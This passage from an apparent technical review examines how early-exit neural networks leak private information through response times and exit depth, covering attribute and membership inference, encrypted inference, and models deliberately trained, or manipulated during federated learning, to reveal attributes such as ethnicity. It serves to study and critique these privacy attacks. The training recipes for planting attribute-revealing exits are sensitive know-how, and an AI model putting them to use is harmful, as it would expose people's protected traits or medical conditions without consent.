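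The range for moles should be wider still. The researchers enlarged the dataset with altered copies of the photographs. The training set is exactly four times the size of the original, so it probably contains about four versions of each mole. The 432 test images therefore show fewer than 432 different moles. Copies of the same mole may also appear in both the timing profile and the test. The attack network receives only a response time, so it probably couldn't memorise many individual moles, but the copies still make the sample less informative than 432 different moles would be.

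The experiments also favoured the attacker because the timing profile and the victims' images came from the same dataset. In a real clinic, a different camera or mix of patients could change how often images with each diagnosis exit early.

Akinsanya and Brennan argue that small clusters still matter because exposing even a few people may seriously breach their privacy. The argument is reasonable if the cluster's high success rate is real. If 5.42 percent of 10,000 job applicants fell into a cluster where an attacker could guess their age group with 94 percent accuracy, 542 people would be affected. The attacker can also tell which cluster a response belongs to and ignore the others.

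The paper also counts any correct determination of an input's attribute as a privacy violation. By that standard, an attacker who guessed by coin toss for each mole would violate the privacy of about half the patients without measuring anything. A cluster of four images can't show that the attacker does better than chance, even if the consequences for the people in it would be serious.

### How confidence thresholds change the leak

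Operators can change how much a network leaks by adjusting its confidence thresholds. Akinsanya and Brennan tested strict, balanced and relaxed thresholds. The table shows their results for moles, including the average number of bits, calculated from the cluster rates as above.

| Network | Thresholds | Model accuracy | Running time (s) | Success in fastest cluster | Share in fastest cluster | Average leak (bits) |
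|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RANet | Strict | 87.2% | 55.8 | 100% | 0.5% | 0.12 |
| RANet | Balanced | 87.0% | 49.0 | 95.0% | 23.4% | 0.22 |
| RANet | Relaxed | 84.1% | 37.9 | 65.1% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| MSDNet | Strict | 87.0% | 48.6 | 100% | 3.7% | 0.18 |
| MSDNet | Balanced | 86.8% | 46.5 | 89.3% | 20.8% | 0.14 |
| MSDNet | Relaxed | 83.3% | 37.1 | 67.0% | 49.3% | 0.06 |

With strict thresholds, only the images that are easiest for the network to classify exit early. Nearly all of them are benign, so a fast answer reveals a lot about the diagnosis, but fast answers are rare. With relaxed thresholds, more of the malignant moles also exit early, so a fast answer reveals less. The average leak depends on both how much a fast answer reveals and how often one occurs. It was highest with balanced thresholds for RANet and with strict ones for MSDNet. Relaxed thresholds leaked least in both networks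 but reduced accuracy by about three percentage points.

The pattern was less consistent for faces. The success rate in Branchy-AlexNet's fastest cluster fell from 100 percent with strict thresholds to 78.3 percent with balanced ones and 36.8 percent with relaxed ones, when the cluster held almost half of the images. But the 100 percent rate came from only 0.72 percent of the images, or about five faces in the test. For the Shallow-Deep Network, relaxing the thresholds lowered the success rate in the best cluster from 94.3 to 56.6 percent but raised the overall rate from 43.2 to 47.5 percent. An operator who looked only at the best cluster would have thought the change made the network safer.

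BlockDrop and SkipNet have no confidence thresholds to adjust, but Akinsanya and Brennan found that deeper versions leaked more. On CIFAR-10, the attack's overall success rate was 25.9 percent for BlockDrop with 54 blocks and 10.7 percent with 15 blocks, which is within the range of chance. For SkipNet, it was 17.6 percent with 54 blocks and 15.8 percent with 18. Akinsanya and Brennan suggest that deeper networks leak more because they have more routes, which can divide the images into more groups.

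### Reading exits from encrypted traffic

In Kannan and colleagues' setup, the sensor contacts the server only when the first exit isn't confident enough. An eavesdropper can therefore tell from the gaps between messages how many readings the sensor handled without the server, and doesn't need to measure the server's response time.

If the sensor takes one reading per second and sends two messages four seconds apart, the three readings in between must have exited early on the sensor. The number of early exits is the gap between messages divided by the time between readings, minus one. Delays don't affect the count as long as they are much shorter than the time between readings. But a lost message looks like an early exit unless the eavesdropper captures it before it is lost.

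A single decision to stop or continue reveals little when there are many classes. On a task with six human activities, such as walking and sitting, an attacker who saw unrelated readings in random order identified the network's prediction 36.6 percent of the time, compared with 18.1 percent when the network chose its exits at random. With only two possible observations, the attacker can guess at most two different activities, so the success rate can at most roughly double.

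An attacker can guess an input's class more accurately from several readings of that class than from one. In the speech example, ten utterances of "on" produce about six early exits on average, and ten of "off" produce about three. If the attacker guesses "on" when at least five of the ten exit early, the success rate is about 82 percent, compared with 64 percent for a single utterance. The number of early exits in ten readings can take 11 values, so it can also help distinguish more than two classes.

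Kannan and colleagues tested this on ten tasks, including activity recognition, spoken commands, traffic signs and handwritten digits. They grouped the inputs into blocks of ten, eight from one class and two chosen at random. The attacker counted the exits in each block and used an ensemble of 100 decision trees to guess the network's most frequent prediction, even if that prediction was wrong. Akinsanya and Brennan's attacker instead tries to guess the true class.

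On average, the attack was 1.85 times as accurate as it was against a network that exits at random, where the attacker can only guess. This figure is an average of worst cases, because the researchers tried 21 rates of early exit for each task and kept the attacker's best result. An operator who uses just one rate may leak less. The attack was also tested on blocks of inputs that were mostly of one kind, which is a strong assumption for some of the tasks. A camera that photographs traffic signs, for example, wouldn't normally see eight of the same kind out of every ten.

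In some cases the attacker recovered over 80 percent of the predictions. The highest figure was 100 percent, for detecting adulterated strawberry purée, a task with only two classes and a test set of 198 samples, enough for just 19 full blocks. On CIFAR-100 the attacker rarely named the right class, but when it ranked all 100 classes from most to least likely, the correct one came about 34th to 36th on average, compared with 48th when the exits were random.

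These attackers had a copy of the target network to practise on. Kannan and colleagues also tested attackers who had to train a substitute on a related task, and they were still 1.56 times as accurate as guessing. In one test, the substitute recognised spoken digits and the target recognised handwritten ones. The attacker guessed the target's prediction correctly 20.2 percent of the time, compared with 12.6 percent for random exits and 27.4 percent for an attacker with a copy of the target. Some digits, such as zero and seven, were about equally easy for both networks. But six exited early more often in the handwriting network than in the speech network, which is one reason the substitute worked less well than a copy.

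To test the attack outside a simulation, the researchers ran the activity network on a small, low-power processor that sent an encrypted Bluetooth message to a server whenever a reading failed to exit early. They recorded the traffic and discarded 5 percent of the packets to imitate a poor connection. The attacker still recovered every exit decision and correctly guessed the activity in 52 percent of the blocks, compared with 12 percent when the exits were random. With only 50 blocks, the 52 percent could be off by about 14 percentage points, which would still leave it well above 12 percent.

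A network split between one sensor and one server reveals only whether a reading stopped on the sensor. In simulations where the attacker could see every exit, networks with more exits leaked more information. Across four tasks, the attacker's success was 2.20 times that of guessing when the network had two exits, 2.53 times with three and 2.79 times with four. An attacker whose timing measurements can distinguish all the exits should therefore learn more than one who sees only whether the sensor sent a message.

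### When the user's decision to stop gives the answer away

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, so the server can classify a photograph without seeing the photograph or the result, but this is slow. *FHE-MENNs*, by Folkerts and Tsoutsos, uses early exits to shorten the computation, but these create a new leak through the user's replies to the server. The server can't read its own results, so it can't tell whether an exit is confident enough. It sends each exit's encrypted answer to the user, who decrypts it and tells the server to stop or continue.

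The server therefore always knows the exit and doesn't need to measure anything. It also owns the model, so it can run its own test images to find out how often each class stops at each exit. In an attack the paper calls TorMENNt, the server combines these rates with Bayes' rule. If *P*(*c*) is the probability of class *c* before the query and *P*(*e* | *c*) is the share of that class that stops at exit *e*, then

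*P*(*c* | *e*) = *P*(*c*) *P*(*e* | *c*) / Σ *P*(*c*′) *P*(*e* | *c*′),

where the sum covers every class *c*′.

One of the networks had five exits and stopped processing about 80 percent of plane images at exit 0, but only about 30 percent of truck images. If a user's image is equally likely to show a plane or a truck, stopping at exit 0 raises the probability of a plane to 73 percent, and continuing past it raises the probability of a truck to 78 percent.

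Folkerts and Tsoutsos tested the attack on five combinations of network and dataset, first with single images and then with batches of same-class images. The CIFAR-10 batches had 90 to 100 images, and the Tiny ImageNet batches had 20 to 25. To classify a batch, the server compares its mix of exits with the usual pattern for each class and picks the closest match.

| Dataset (guessing) | Network | Average time per image | Success, single image | Success, batch |
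|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10%) | BinaryNet | 25 min | 23.5% | 47.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 14 min | 15.8% | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 23 min | 18.7% | 67.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet (0.5%) | VGG | 84 min | 1.35% | 6.79% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet | 152 min | 1.58% | 7.53% |

Even with nearly 100 images, the server often guessed the wrong class. Two classes that use the exits in almost the same proportions are hard to tell apart however many images the user sends, and the server can only estimate those proportions from its test images. Users don't normally send 100 pictures of the same kind of object, so the single-image results are a better guide for most services. The batch results are more relevant to something like a fixed camera that keeps photographing the same scene.

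The exit taken for one image can reveal at most log₂(number of exits) bits. With five exits, that is 2.32 bits, less than the 3.32 needed to identify one of ten equally likely classes. The limit grows with every image, so a user who sends many related images can reveal much more. Folkerts and Tsoutsos call the leak weak and say it might show that a user sent a picture of a car but is unlikely to reveal the make or the number plate. They also say exits might reveal properties other than the class, such as the brightness of an image.

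Someone outside the server could carry out the same attack if they could tell when the computation stopped, for instance from the network traffic. They would also need to know how often images of each class stop at each exit, which they could estimate by sending their own images. Noise from network delays would offer little protection, because delays on an ordinary internet connection last only milliseconds. The whole computation takes many minutes, so neighbouring exits are probably minutes apart.

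## Inferring training data from exit depth

A client can time its queries to infer the exit each input took, which helps it judge whether the input was in the training data. Training adjusts a network's weights to raise the probability of the correct class for each training example, so the network tends to be more confident about training examples (members) than about similar inputs outside the training data (non-members). Members therefore tend to pass the confidence threshold sooner and leave at earlier exits. Li and colleagues observed this in networks for photographs and shopping records.

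Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 training examples (members) and 1,000 other inputs (non-members), and 600 of the members and 450 of the non-members leave at exit 0. If the attacker guesses "member" for exit 0 and "non-member" for every later exit, 1,150 of the 2,000 guesses (600 + 550) are correct. That is 57.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The exit helps only a little because easy inputs leave early whether or not they are members.

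### Why multi-exit networks seem to leak less

Li and colleagues first ran three existing kinds of membership inference, without using exit information, on multi-exit networks and on ordinary networks with the same backbones. All three rely on a shadow model.

- In a score-based attack, the attacker trains a small neural network, the attack model, to recognise members from the class probabilities.
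- In a gradient-based attack, the attack model also receives the target's internal values and the gradient of its loss, which requires full access to the target.
- In a label-only attack, the attacker sees just the predicted class. The attacker alters the input until the class changes, and guesses "member" if this takes a large alteration.

The tests covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and three sets of personal records: Purchases (shopping histories), Locations (places people visited) and Texas (hospital discharges). Half the examples in each test were members, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

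| Attack | Network and data | Success, ordinary network | Success, multi-exit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based | ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 71.2% | 54.1% |
| Score-based | VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 87.4% | 59.1% |
| Label-only | 18-layer fully connected network, Locations | 88.7% | 78.3% |

Early exits therefore seem to protect the training data, though reduced overfitting, the usual explanation, does not seem to be the reason. Researchers often measure overfitting as a model's accuracy on the training data minus its accuracy on new data. This gap was almost the same with and without exits, at least for VGG-16 and WideResNet-32 on CIFAR-10.

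Li and colleagues instead compared the losses of members and non-members. An example's loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct class. To measure how far apart two distributions *P* and *Q* are, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*),

where *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, and KL(*P* ‖ *M*) is the sum of *P* log(*P*/*M*) over all outcomes. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. It also equals the number of bits that one observation reveals about membership when members and non-members are equally common. In the example above, learning whether an input left at exit 0 reveals only about 0.016 bit.

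The two loss distributions diverged less in multi-exit networks than in ordinary ones, and the divergence fell as the number of exits grew. Within one network, they diverged more for examples that left at deeper exits. Li and colleagues explain that a deeper exit comes after more layers, which can memorise more of the training data. Networks with more exits let more examples leave before they reach the layers that overfit most.

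The stopping rule probably contributes too. Li and colleagues set the confidence threshold for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at 0.9, so any image that exits early with the right answer has a loss of at most −ln 0.9, or 0.105, whether or not it is a member. The full network might have given a member a probability of 0.9999 and a non-member 0.95, but an early exit hides that difference. The last exit has no threshold, so its losses can vary more. This effect should be weaker on CIFAR-100, where the VGG-16 threshold was only 0.2 and a correct early answer could have a loss of up to 1.6.

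### Adding the exit to the attack

The exit index gives the attacker information that the final probabilities don't. If a query stops at exit 3 with a confidence of 0.95, the attacker learns that the confidence at exits 0, 1 and 2 was below the threshold. In Li and colleagues' hybrid attack, the attacker finds the exit index and adds it to an existing attack.

For score-based and gradient-based attacks, the attacker converts the index to a one-hot code, a list with a 1 at the exit's position and 0s elsewhere. Exit 2 of a six-exit network becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). The attack model receives this list along with its usual inputs and learns from the shadow model how exit and confidence together relate to membership.

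A label-only attack has no attack model to extend, so the attacker sorts the examples by exit and uses the shadow model to set a separate threshold for each exit. An alteration large enough to suggest membership at exit 0 may then be too small at exit 5.

Li and colleagues tested the hybrid attack with three attackers, each knowing less than the one before. Adversary 1 receives the exit index directly from the model and can train a shadow model with the same architecture on similar data. For a multi-exit WideResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-100, the index raised the attack's success from 67.99 to 76.81 percent. The gain was much smaller for gradient-based attacks, probably because a network's internal values already reveal a lot about where the query stopped.

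Adversary 2 has to infer the exit by clustering response times. With one model per graphics card, adversary 2 did about as well as adversary 1.

Adversary 3 also relies on timing, but its shadow model differs from the target in architecture or in the source of its training data. With a VGG-16 as the shadow model for a WideResNet-32, the score-based attack succeeded 72.05 percent of the time without the exit and 79.35 percent with it. The table compares adversaries 2 and 3 on CIFAR-100 and, for the fully connected networks, on Purchases. The figures for different architectures are averages over three shadow models.

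| Target | Same architecture, without exit | Same architecture, with exit | Different architecture, without exit | Different architecture, with exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 64.7% | 67.6% | 64.7% | 67.7% |
| ResNet-56 | 54.5% | 55.4% | 54.5% | 55.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 60.1% | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.8% |
| WideResNet-32 | 71.9% | 79.4% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Fully connected, 1,024 units per layer | 77.3% | 84.2% | 77.2% | 84.1% |
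| Fully connected, 3,072 units per layer | 68.3% | 80.4% | 68.6% | 80.3% |

The gain ranges from less than 1 percentage point to about 12, so the headline WideResNet result is not typical of the image networks. Differences in the confidence threshold may explain part of this range. On CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8 for WideResNet-32 but between 0.2 and 0.4 for the other three networks, low enough for many unfamiliar images to exit early. The threshold can't be the whole explanation, because it was 0.7 for the Texas hospital records, where the gain was only about 2 points.

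Changing the shadow model's training data made little difference either. With a shadow model trained on Purchases, the attack on a network trained on the Texas records had a success rate of 71.6 percent without the exit and 73.6 percent with it. With a shadow model trained on CIFAR-10, the rates for a network trained on Tiny ImageNet were 66.7 and 75.8 percent.

Li and colleagues describe adversary 3 as "model-free and data-free", which overstates the result. The attacker still needs data and a shadow model, and the reported tests change either the architecture or the data, but never both. The results show that the attack model learns a rule that works almost anywhere, presumably that a confident early answer suggests the example was in the training data. But such a general rule can't account for how difficult each example is.

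Adding early exits to a VGG-16 also reduces how much it leaks, by Li and colleagues' own measure. On CIFAR-100, the hybrid attack succeeded about 68 percent of the time against the multi-exit VGG-16, while the ordinary score-based attack succeeded 87 percent of the time against the VGG-16 without early exits. The researchers call the risk from the hybrid attack "much more severe", but they are comparing it with older attacks on the same multi-exit networks.

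### When the exit index is wrong

An attack can do worse with a wrong exit index than with none. Li and colleagues tested an attacker who couldn't use response times and had to guess the exit from the class probabilities. The guesses were right about 70 percent of the time for networks with two exits and 45 percent for those with five or six. With these guesses, the hybrid attack did worse than the ordinary attack in most cases.

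Li and colleagues nevertheless claim that the hybrid attack stays strong even when the accuracy of the exit indices falls by more than 30 percent. That claim may come from a labelling mistake, because two labels in the published results appear to be swapped. For one simulation of a noisy connection, they report an attack success rate of 89 percent on CIFAR-100 and an exit accuracy of 68 percent, even with hardly any noise. A success rate of 89 percent would be far above the paper's other score-based results for multi-exit networks on CIFAR-100, whereas 68 percent matches the hybrid attack's result for VGG-16.

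The accuracy of the exit indices appears to have fallen from 89.4 percent with little noise to 73.9 percent with the most noise and a single query per input, and the attack's success from 67.7 to 58.3 percent. The 58.3 percent is lower than the 64.7 percent that the ordinary attack achieves against VGG-16 without measuring time.

The attack model fails in this way because it relies too much on exit indices, having been trained on a shadow model whose indices are nearly all correct. An attacker could avoid this by adding realistic timing errors to the shadow model's indices before training the attack model. The attack model would then learn to give less weight to an unreliable index, and should do about as well as the ordinary attack even when the timing is useless.

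### What average accuracy hides

All of these success rates are averages over equal numbers of members and non-members. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that such averages measure privacy threats poorly. They compare two hypothetical attacks that have the same average accuracy, though only the first seriously harms anyone. The first identifies a known 0.1 percent of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The second is right 50.05 percent of the time for every user.

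"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" recommends reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members of the training set that the attack identifies) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly calls members). On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, an attack that labelled low-loss examples as members was 60 percent accurate. But only 48 percent of the 1 percent of examples with the lowest losses were members, while all of the 1 percent with the highest losses were non-members. The attack could therefore confidently identify some non-members but no members.

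Exit depth probably has the same weakness, since a late exit suggests a non-member but an early exit may just mean that the input is easy. In the example at the start of this section, guessing "member" for every input that leaves at exit 0 mislabels 45 percent of the non-members. The attacker could reduce the false-positive rate to 0.1 percent by guessing "member" for a few of these inputs at random, but would then find only 0.13 percent of the members. The hybrid attack, which also uses the class probabilities, may do better, but Li and colleagues report only its accuracy.

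Carlini and colleagues tested several older attacks on ordinary CIFAR-100 networks. One used shadow models and a trained attack model, the same basic method as Li and colleagues' score-based attack.

| Attack on CIFAR-100 | Average accuracy | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the loss | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models and a trained attack model | 74.5% | 1.6% |
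| Guesses only about unusual examples | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| Loss adjusted for each example's difficulty | 69.1% | 7.4% |
| Likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The attack with the lowest accuracy found more members than either of the first two, so the hybrid attack's accuracy gain of 7 or 8 points is weak evidence of how many people it could expose.

Members are also much rarer in practice than in these tests. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 people are in a hospital's training data, and an attack correctly classifies 79 percent of members and 79 percent of non-members. It would flag 79 members and 2,079 non-members, so fewer than 4 percent of the people it flagged would be members. *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2020) had already warned that high false-alarm rates were being hidden by reporting only accuracy, precision and recall for members.

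More recent papers such as *ImpMIA* (2025) and *LeakBoost* (2026) use the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate as a main measure. Even this measure can mislead when members are rare, as *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) points out. Among the same 10,000 people, an attacker with a false-positive rate of 1 percent would wrongly flag 99 non-members, about as many as there are members to find. LiRA's rates in the table would give a far more useful result, with about 28 members and 10 non-members flagged.

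An overall false-positive rate can also hide large differences between groups. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) found that the rate in some subpopulations was up to several thousand times higher than in the whole dataset. An attack based on exit depth may have a high false-positive rate for typical examples of a class, because they exit early whether or not they were in the training data.

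The target networks may also have made the attacks look stronger. Li and colleagues' multi-exit VGG-16 was only 80.6 percent accurate on new CIFAR-10 images, partly because they trained it on a quarter of the dataset. Carlini and colleagues trained a ResNet to 92 percent accuracy on half of the training images. They also found that attacks tend to be more successful on average against models with a larger gap between training and test accuracy, so a well-trained commercial model might leak less than the networks in these experiments.

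### Comparing each example with itself

LiRA works better because it accounts for how difficult each example is. The attacker trains many shadow models, half with the example and half without it, and records the probability *p* that each gives to the correct class. The attacker then converts *p* to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which roughly follows a bell curve, and fits one curve to the values from models trained with the example and another to the values from those trained without it. Finally, the attacker checks which curve better fits the target's answer. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models for the results in the table.

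An attacker could treat exit depth in the same way. A typical photograph of a cat might leave at exit 0 in nearly every shadow model, so an early exit would not help the attacker infer membership. An unusual photograph might leave at exit 0 in 80 percent of the models trained with it but only 5 percent of the others. An early exit from the target would then multiply the odds of membership by 16. A 1 percent chance of membership would rise to about 14 percent, so the attacker would still need other evidence, such as the class probabilities.

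Li and colleagues' hybrid attack makes no such comparison. It may therefore underestimate how much exits reveal about unusual examples, while its average accuracy overstates the threat to more typical ones. *GATEBLEED* (2025) uses timing differences in a processor's matrix unit. It identified 78 percent of an early-exit model's members but wrongly flagged 16 percent of non-members, so it doesn't show how much exits reveal at a low false-positive rate.

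The closest recent parallel comes from mixture-of-experts language models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many smaller networks called experts. In *When Routing Reveals Membership*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who sees both the model's token probabilities and a log of the router's decisions. They combined many existing attacks that use only the model's outputs, then added the average probability with which the router chose each expert.

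The researchers tested three models, each fine-tuned separately on scientific papers, computer code and Wikipedia articles. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the routing data increased the share of members found in all nine combinations, by 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points. For one model fine-tuned on scientific papers, the share rose from 86.9 to 95.3 percent. The gain was about as large when the researchers left the router unchanged during fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning leaves traces of membership in the model's internal values, and that the router's choices expose some of those traces.

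An exit's confidence also depends on a network's internal values, so the exit index could add to a strong attack in the same way. But the router log contains a separate number for every expert in every layer, with no timing errors. The exit index has at most six possible values in Li and colleagues' networks, and the attacker has to infer it from noisy response times. The output-only attacks on the fine-tuned language models were already very successful, so the size of the routing gain is a poor guide to how much exit depth would add for a model that leaks less.

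## Models trained to leak through their exits

The leak described so far is an unintended result of training. Someone who can influence the training can make the leak much stronger by teaching the network to send inputs with a chosen attribute to one particular exit. The attribute can be unrelated to the network's task. For example, a model that estimates people's ages could reveal their ethnicity through its response times.

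Tian and colleagues developed this attack for a scenario in which a cloud company supplies the model but can't see what happens inside the trusted execution environment. Before deployment, the company picks an attribute and an exit, then trains the model so that inputs with the attribute stop at that exit and other inputs stop elsewhere. Later it times each query and guesses that the input has the attribute if the time matches that exit.

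### Training an exit to mark an attribute

The company can choose where a query stops by controlling the network's confidence at each exit. For inputs with the attribute, the network must have high confidence at the designated exit and low confidence at every earlier one. For all other inputs, it must have low confidence at the designated exit and high confidence at the earlier ones. Suppose a network has six exits, numbered 0 to 5, and the company designates exit 4 for white men. A photograph of a white man should pass exits 0 to 3 and stop at exit 4. A photograph of anyone else should stop at one of exits 0 to 3 or continue to exit 5.

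Tian and colleagues control the confidence mainly through label smoothing. A training label normally gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Smoothing takes a share *ε* from the correct class and divides it equally among the others. With ten classes and an *ε* of 0.6, the correct class gets 0.4 and each of the others about 0.07. A network trained on such labels should still rank the correct class first, but with a confidence far below a threshold of 0.9. At the designated exit, the company smooths the labels only of inputs without the attribute. At earlier exits it smooths only those of inputs with the attribute, and at later exits it uses ordinary labels for all inputs.

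*ε* depends on the number of classes. With two classes, an *ε* of 0.6 would give the wrong class a higher probability than the correct one. Tian and colleagues used 0.4 for their two-class dataset.

They also add a term based on entropy, which is low when the network is confident. The term is the covariance between an input's entropy and a label that is 1 for inputs with the attribute and 0 for the rest. It equals

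*a*(1 − *a*)(*H*₁ − *H*₀),

where *a* is the share of inputs with the attribute, *H*₁ is their average entropy and *H*₀ is the average entropy of the others. Training lowers this number at the designated exit, which makes the network more confident about inputs with the attribute than about the rest. At earlier exits the two groups swap places.

The attack depends most on how the earlier exits are trained. When Tian and colleagues trained those exits normally, the share of inputs for white men that left at the designated exit fell from 79 percent to 0.4 percent, because nearly all of them had already left. When they trained the designated exit normally, 90 percent of the inputs for white men left there, but so did many inputs for other people.

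The company starts from a normally trained multi-exit network and trains it further with the new objective. Training with that objective from scratch reduced accuracy on the model's own task by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 5 on faces.

### Ten attributes and how well the exit revealed them

Tian and colleagues tested ten attributes on four datasets:

- In CIFAR-10, they turned a random tenth of the images grey or added one of two kinds of noise, speckle or Gaussian.
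- In a subset of VGGFace2, the model identifies which of 50 people a photograph shows, and the attributes combine sex with age, ethnicity or hair colour.
- In UTKFace, the model classifies a face by race, and the attributes are "child" and "senior".
- In BreakHis, the model classifies microscope images of breast tumours as benign or malignant. The attributes are adenosis and fibroadenoma, two benign conditions.

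Each attribute applied to fewer than a fifth of the images, so an attacker could be right more than 80 percent of the time by always answering "no". Tian and colleagues therefore report precision and recall instead of the attack success rate. Precision is the share of images stopping at the designated exit that really have the attribute. Recall is the share of all images with the attribute that stop there. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high:

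F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Out of 1,000 face photographs, for example, 145 show white men. About 115 of these stop at the designated exit, along with about 4 photographs of other people. Recall is 115/145, or 79 percent, and precision is 115/119, or about 97 percent.

The table shows results for VGG-16 with four to six exits, a threshold of 0.9 and the last early exit as the designated one. "Others stopping there" is the approximate share of images without the attribute that stop at the designated exit, calculated from the other columns. Speedup is the full backbone's computation divided by the multi-exit network's.

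| Attribute | Share of images | Precision | Recall | Others stopping there | F1 | Accuracy change (points) | Speedup, clean → altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 10.0% | 77.5% | 85.0% | 2.7% | 0.81 | −0.21 | 2.16 → 2.08 |
| Speckle noise | 10.0% | 77.9% | 80.3% | 2.5% | 0.78 | −0.65 | 2.10 → 2.07 |
| Gaussian noise | 10.0% | 78.1% | 81.2% | 2.5% | 0.79 | −0.32 | 2.05 → 2.02 |
| Young male | 13.6% | 93.2% | 80.7% | 0.9% | 0.86 | +2.07 | 1.56 → 1.67 |
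| White male | 14.5% | 96.4% | 79.5% | 0.5% | 0.87 | +2.14 | 1.51 → 1.57 |
| Black-haired female | 13.0% | 90.4% | 60.3% | 1.0% | 0.72 | +1.86 | 1.44 → 1.52 |
| Child | 16.4% | 97.3% | 61.1% | 0.3% | 0.75 | +1.44 | 1.50 → 1.55 |
| Senior | 19.3% | 89.4% | 50.2% | 1.4% | 0.64 | +0.94 | 1.47 → 1.43 |
| Adenosis | 6.6% | 43.1% | 53.6% | 5.0% | 0.47 | −1.25 | 3.17 → 2.62 |
| Fibroadenoma | 11.4% | 45.2% | 78.2% | 12.2% | 0.57 | −0.59 | 2.89 → 2.18 |

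These figures use the true exits rather than exits inferred from timing, which makes little difference. The average F1 was 0.73. Tian and colleagues also tried three simpler attacks on unaltered networks: random guessing, treating one exit as the sign of an attribute, and a logistic regression on the exit index. The best of the three for each attribute had an average F1 of 0.25. Answering "yes" to every image would have averaged 0.22, so the unaltered networks revealed very little about these attributes.

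The VGGFace2 results may be partly due to the choice of task. Ethnicity and sex hardly vary between photographs of one person, so the network could have learned to send about seven of its 50 people to the designated exit without learning to recognise white men in general. UTKFace is a better test of an attribute separate from the task. Precision on UTKFace was about as high, but only 61 percent of the children and 50 percent of the seniors left through the designated exit.

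The altered networks' accuracy never fell by more than 1.3 percentage points, and it rose for all five face attributes. But these networks had trained for 100 extra passes through the data. A fair comparison would give the clean networks the same extra training, which might also improve their accuracy.

More than half of the tissue images that stopped at the designated exit didn't have the attribute, but stopping there still raised the probability of adenosis from 7 to 43 percent. The altered networks also needed 21 percent more computation for adenosis and 33 percent more for fibroadenoma. Tian and colleagues think this is because telling these conditions apart is harder than the network's own task of separating benign from malignant, and learning both tasks disturbs its confidence at the early exits, which sends more images to later ones.

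Precision would be lower for a rarer attribute. If only 1 percent of customers' photographs showed white men, about 61 percent of the photographs stopping at the designated exit would show white men. For grey images at the same 1 percent rate, the figure would be 24 percent.

Tian and colleagues also attacked ResNet-56 and MobileNet, with F1 scores of 0.73 and 0.75 for grey images and 0.81 and 0.83 for white men. MobileNet needed 37 percent more computation on CIFAR-10 and 21 percent more on faces, possibly because such a small network has little spare capacity for a second task.

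### Changing the exits or the threshold

Some customers might take only the backbone from the company and attach their own exits, so the company wouldn't know in advance where the exits would be. Tian and colleagues therefore trained the backbone as if every possible exit in the last 40 percent of its layers were the designated one, then removed the exits before releasing it. The simulated customers added four to six exits at random positions. The attack still had a precision above 64 percent and found 70 percent of the grey images and 54 percent of the white men. It fails completely if the customer places no exit in the last 40 percent of the layers.

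Adjusting the confidence threshold doesn't remove the leak either. At thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99, precision stayed above 80 percent on both CIFAR-10 and VGGFace2.

The company can track several attributes at once by giving each its own exit. With white men, non-white women and non-white men assigned to the last three early exits, precision exceeded 83 percent for every group and recall ranged from 61 to 72 percent.

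### One dishonest participant in shared training

An attacker may also be able to create a leak without owning the model. Federated learning lets several parties, such as hospitals with patient records, train one model without pooling their data. A server sends the current model to the participants, each trains it on its own data, and the server combines their changes into the next version.

Akinsanya and Brennan (2026), in *FedLeaks*, present a method for creating timing channels during federated learning. In tests on three datasets and three adaptive architectures, it produced stronger channels than honest training did. Countermeasures that work against accidental channels did not adequately stop the deliberate ones, and they reduced accuracy, efficiency or both so much that the model would have needed extensive retraining.

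In *Timing Channels and Efficiency Attacks in Adaptive Neural Networks*, Akinsanya (2026) traces timing leaks to differences in how confident a network is across attributes. A participant can widen those differences in its own copy of the model before returning the changes to the server.

Averaging weakens the attack because, with ten equally weighted participants, one participant's change moves the joint model only a tenth as far as it would alone. The honest participants also keep training every exit to give confident, correct answers, which reverses some of the attacker's changes in each round. The attacker could multiply its changes by ten, but a server that limits unusually large changes would weaken this tactic. The share of participants an attacker needs to control therefore depends on how the server combines the participants' changes and how many rounds the attacker joins.

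A related attack suggests that a small number of participants can be enough to change where queries stop. In *FedSlowdown* (2026), Akinsanya and Brennan found that one or more participants can make a jointly trained network slow for everybody. On two medical image datasets and four architectures, the attack removed up to 90 to 100 percent of the network's efficiency and made inference take 1.5 to 5 times as long. This attack slows every query, which is a cruder change than sending one group of inputs to one exit, so it doesn't establish how many participants a privacy attack would need.

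Gaining a given share of the participants is much easier in some projects than in others. One dishonest hospital in a group of six already makes up 17 percent, while an attacker would need many fake accounts to reach that share in an app with thousands of users. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) estimates the cost of attacks that aim to lower a joint model's accuracy. With 3,400 honest participants, reaching a 5 percent share took 179 fake ones, cost about 179 dollars, and lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. A 30 percent share cost 1,458 dollars and lowered accuracy by 14.4 points. These sums are small, but fake accounts would be much harder to create on a service that verifies its users.

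### How to notice a manipulated model

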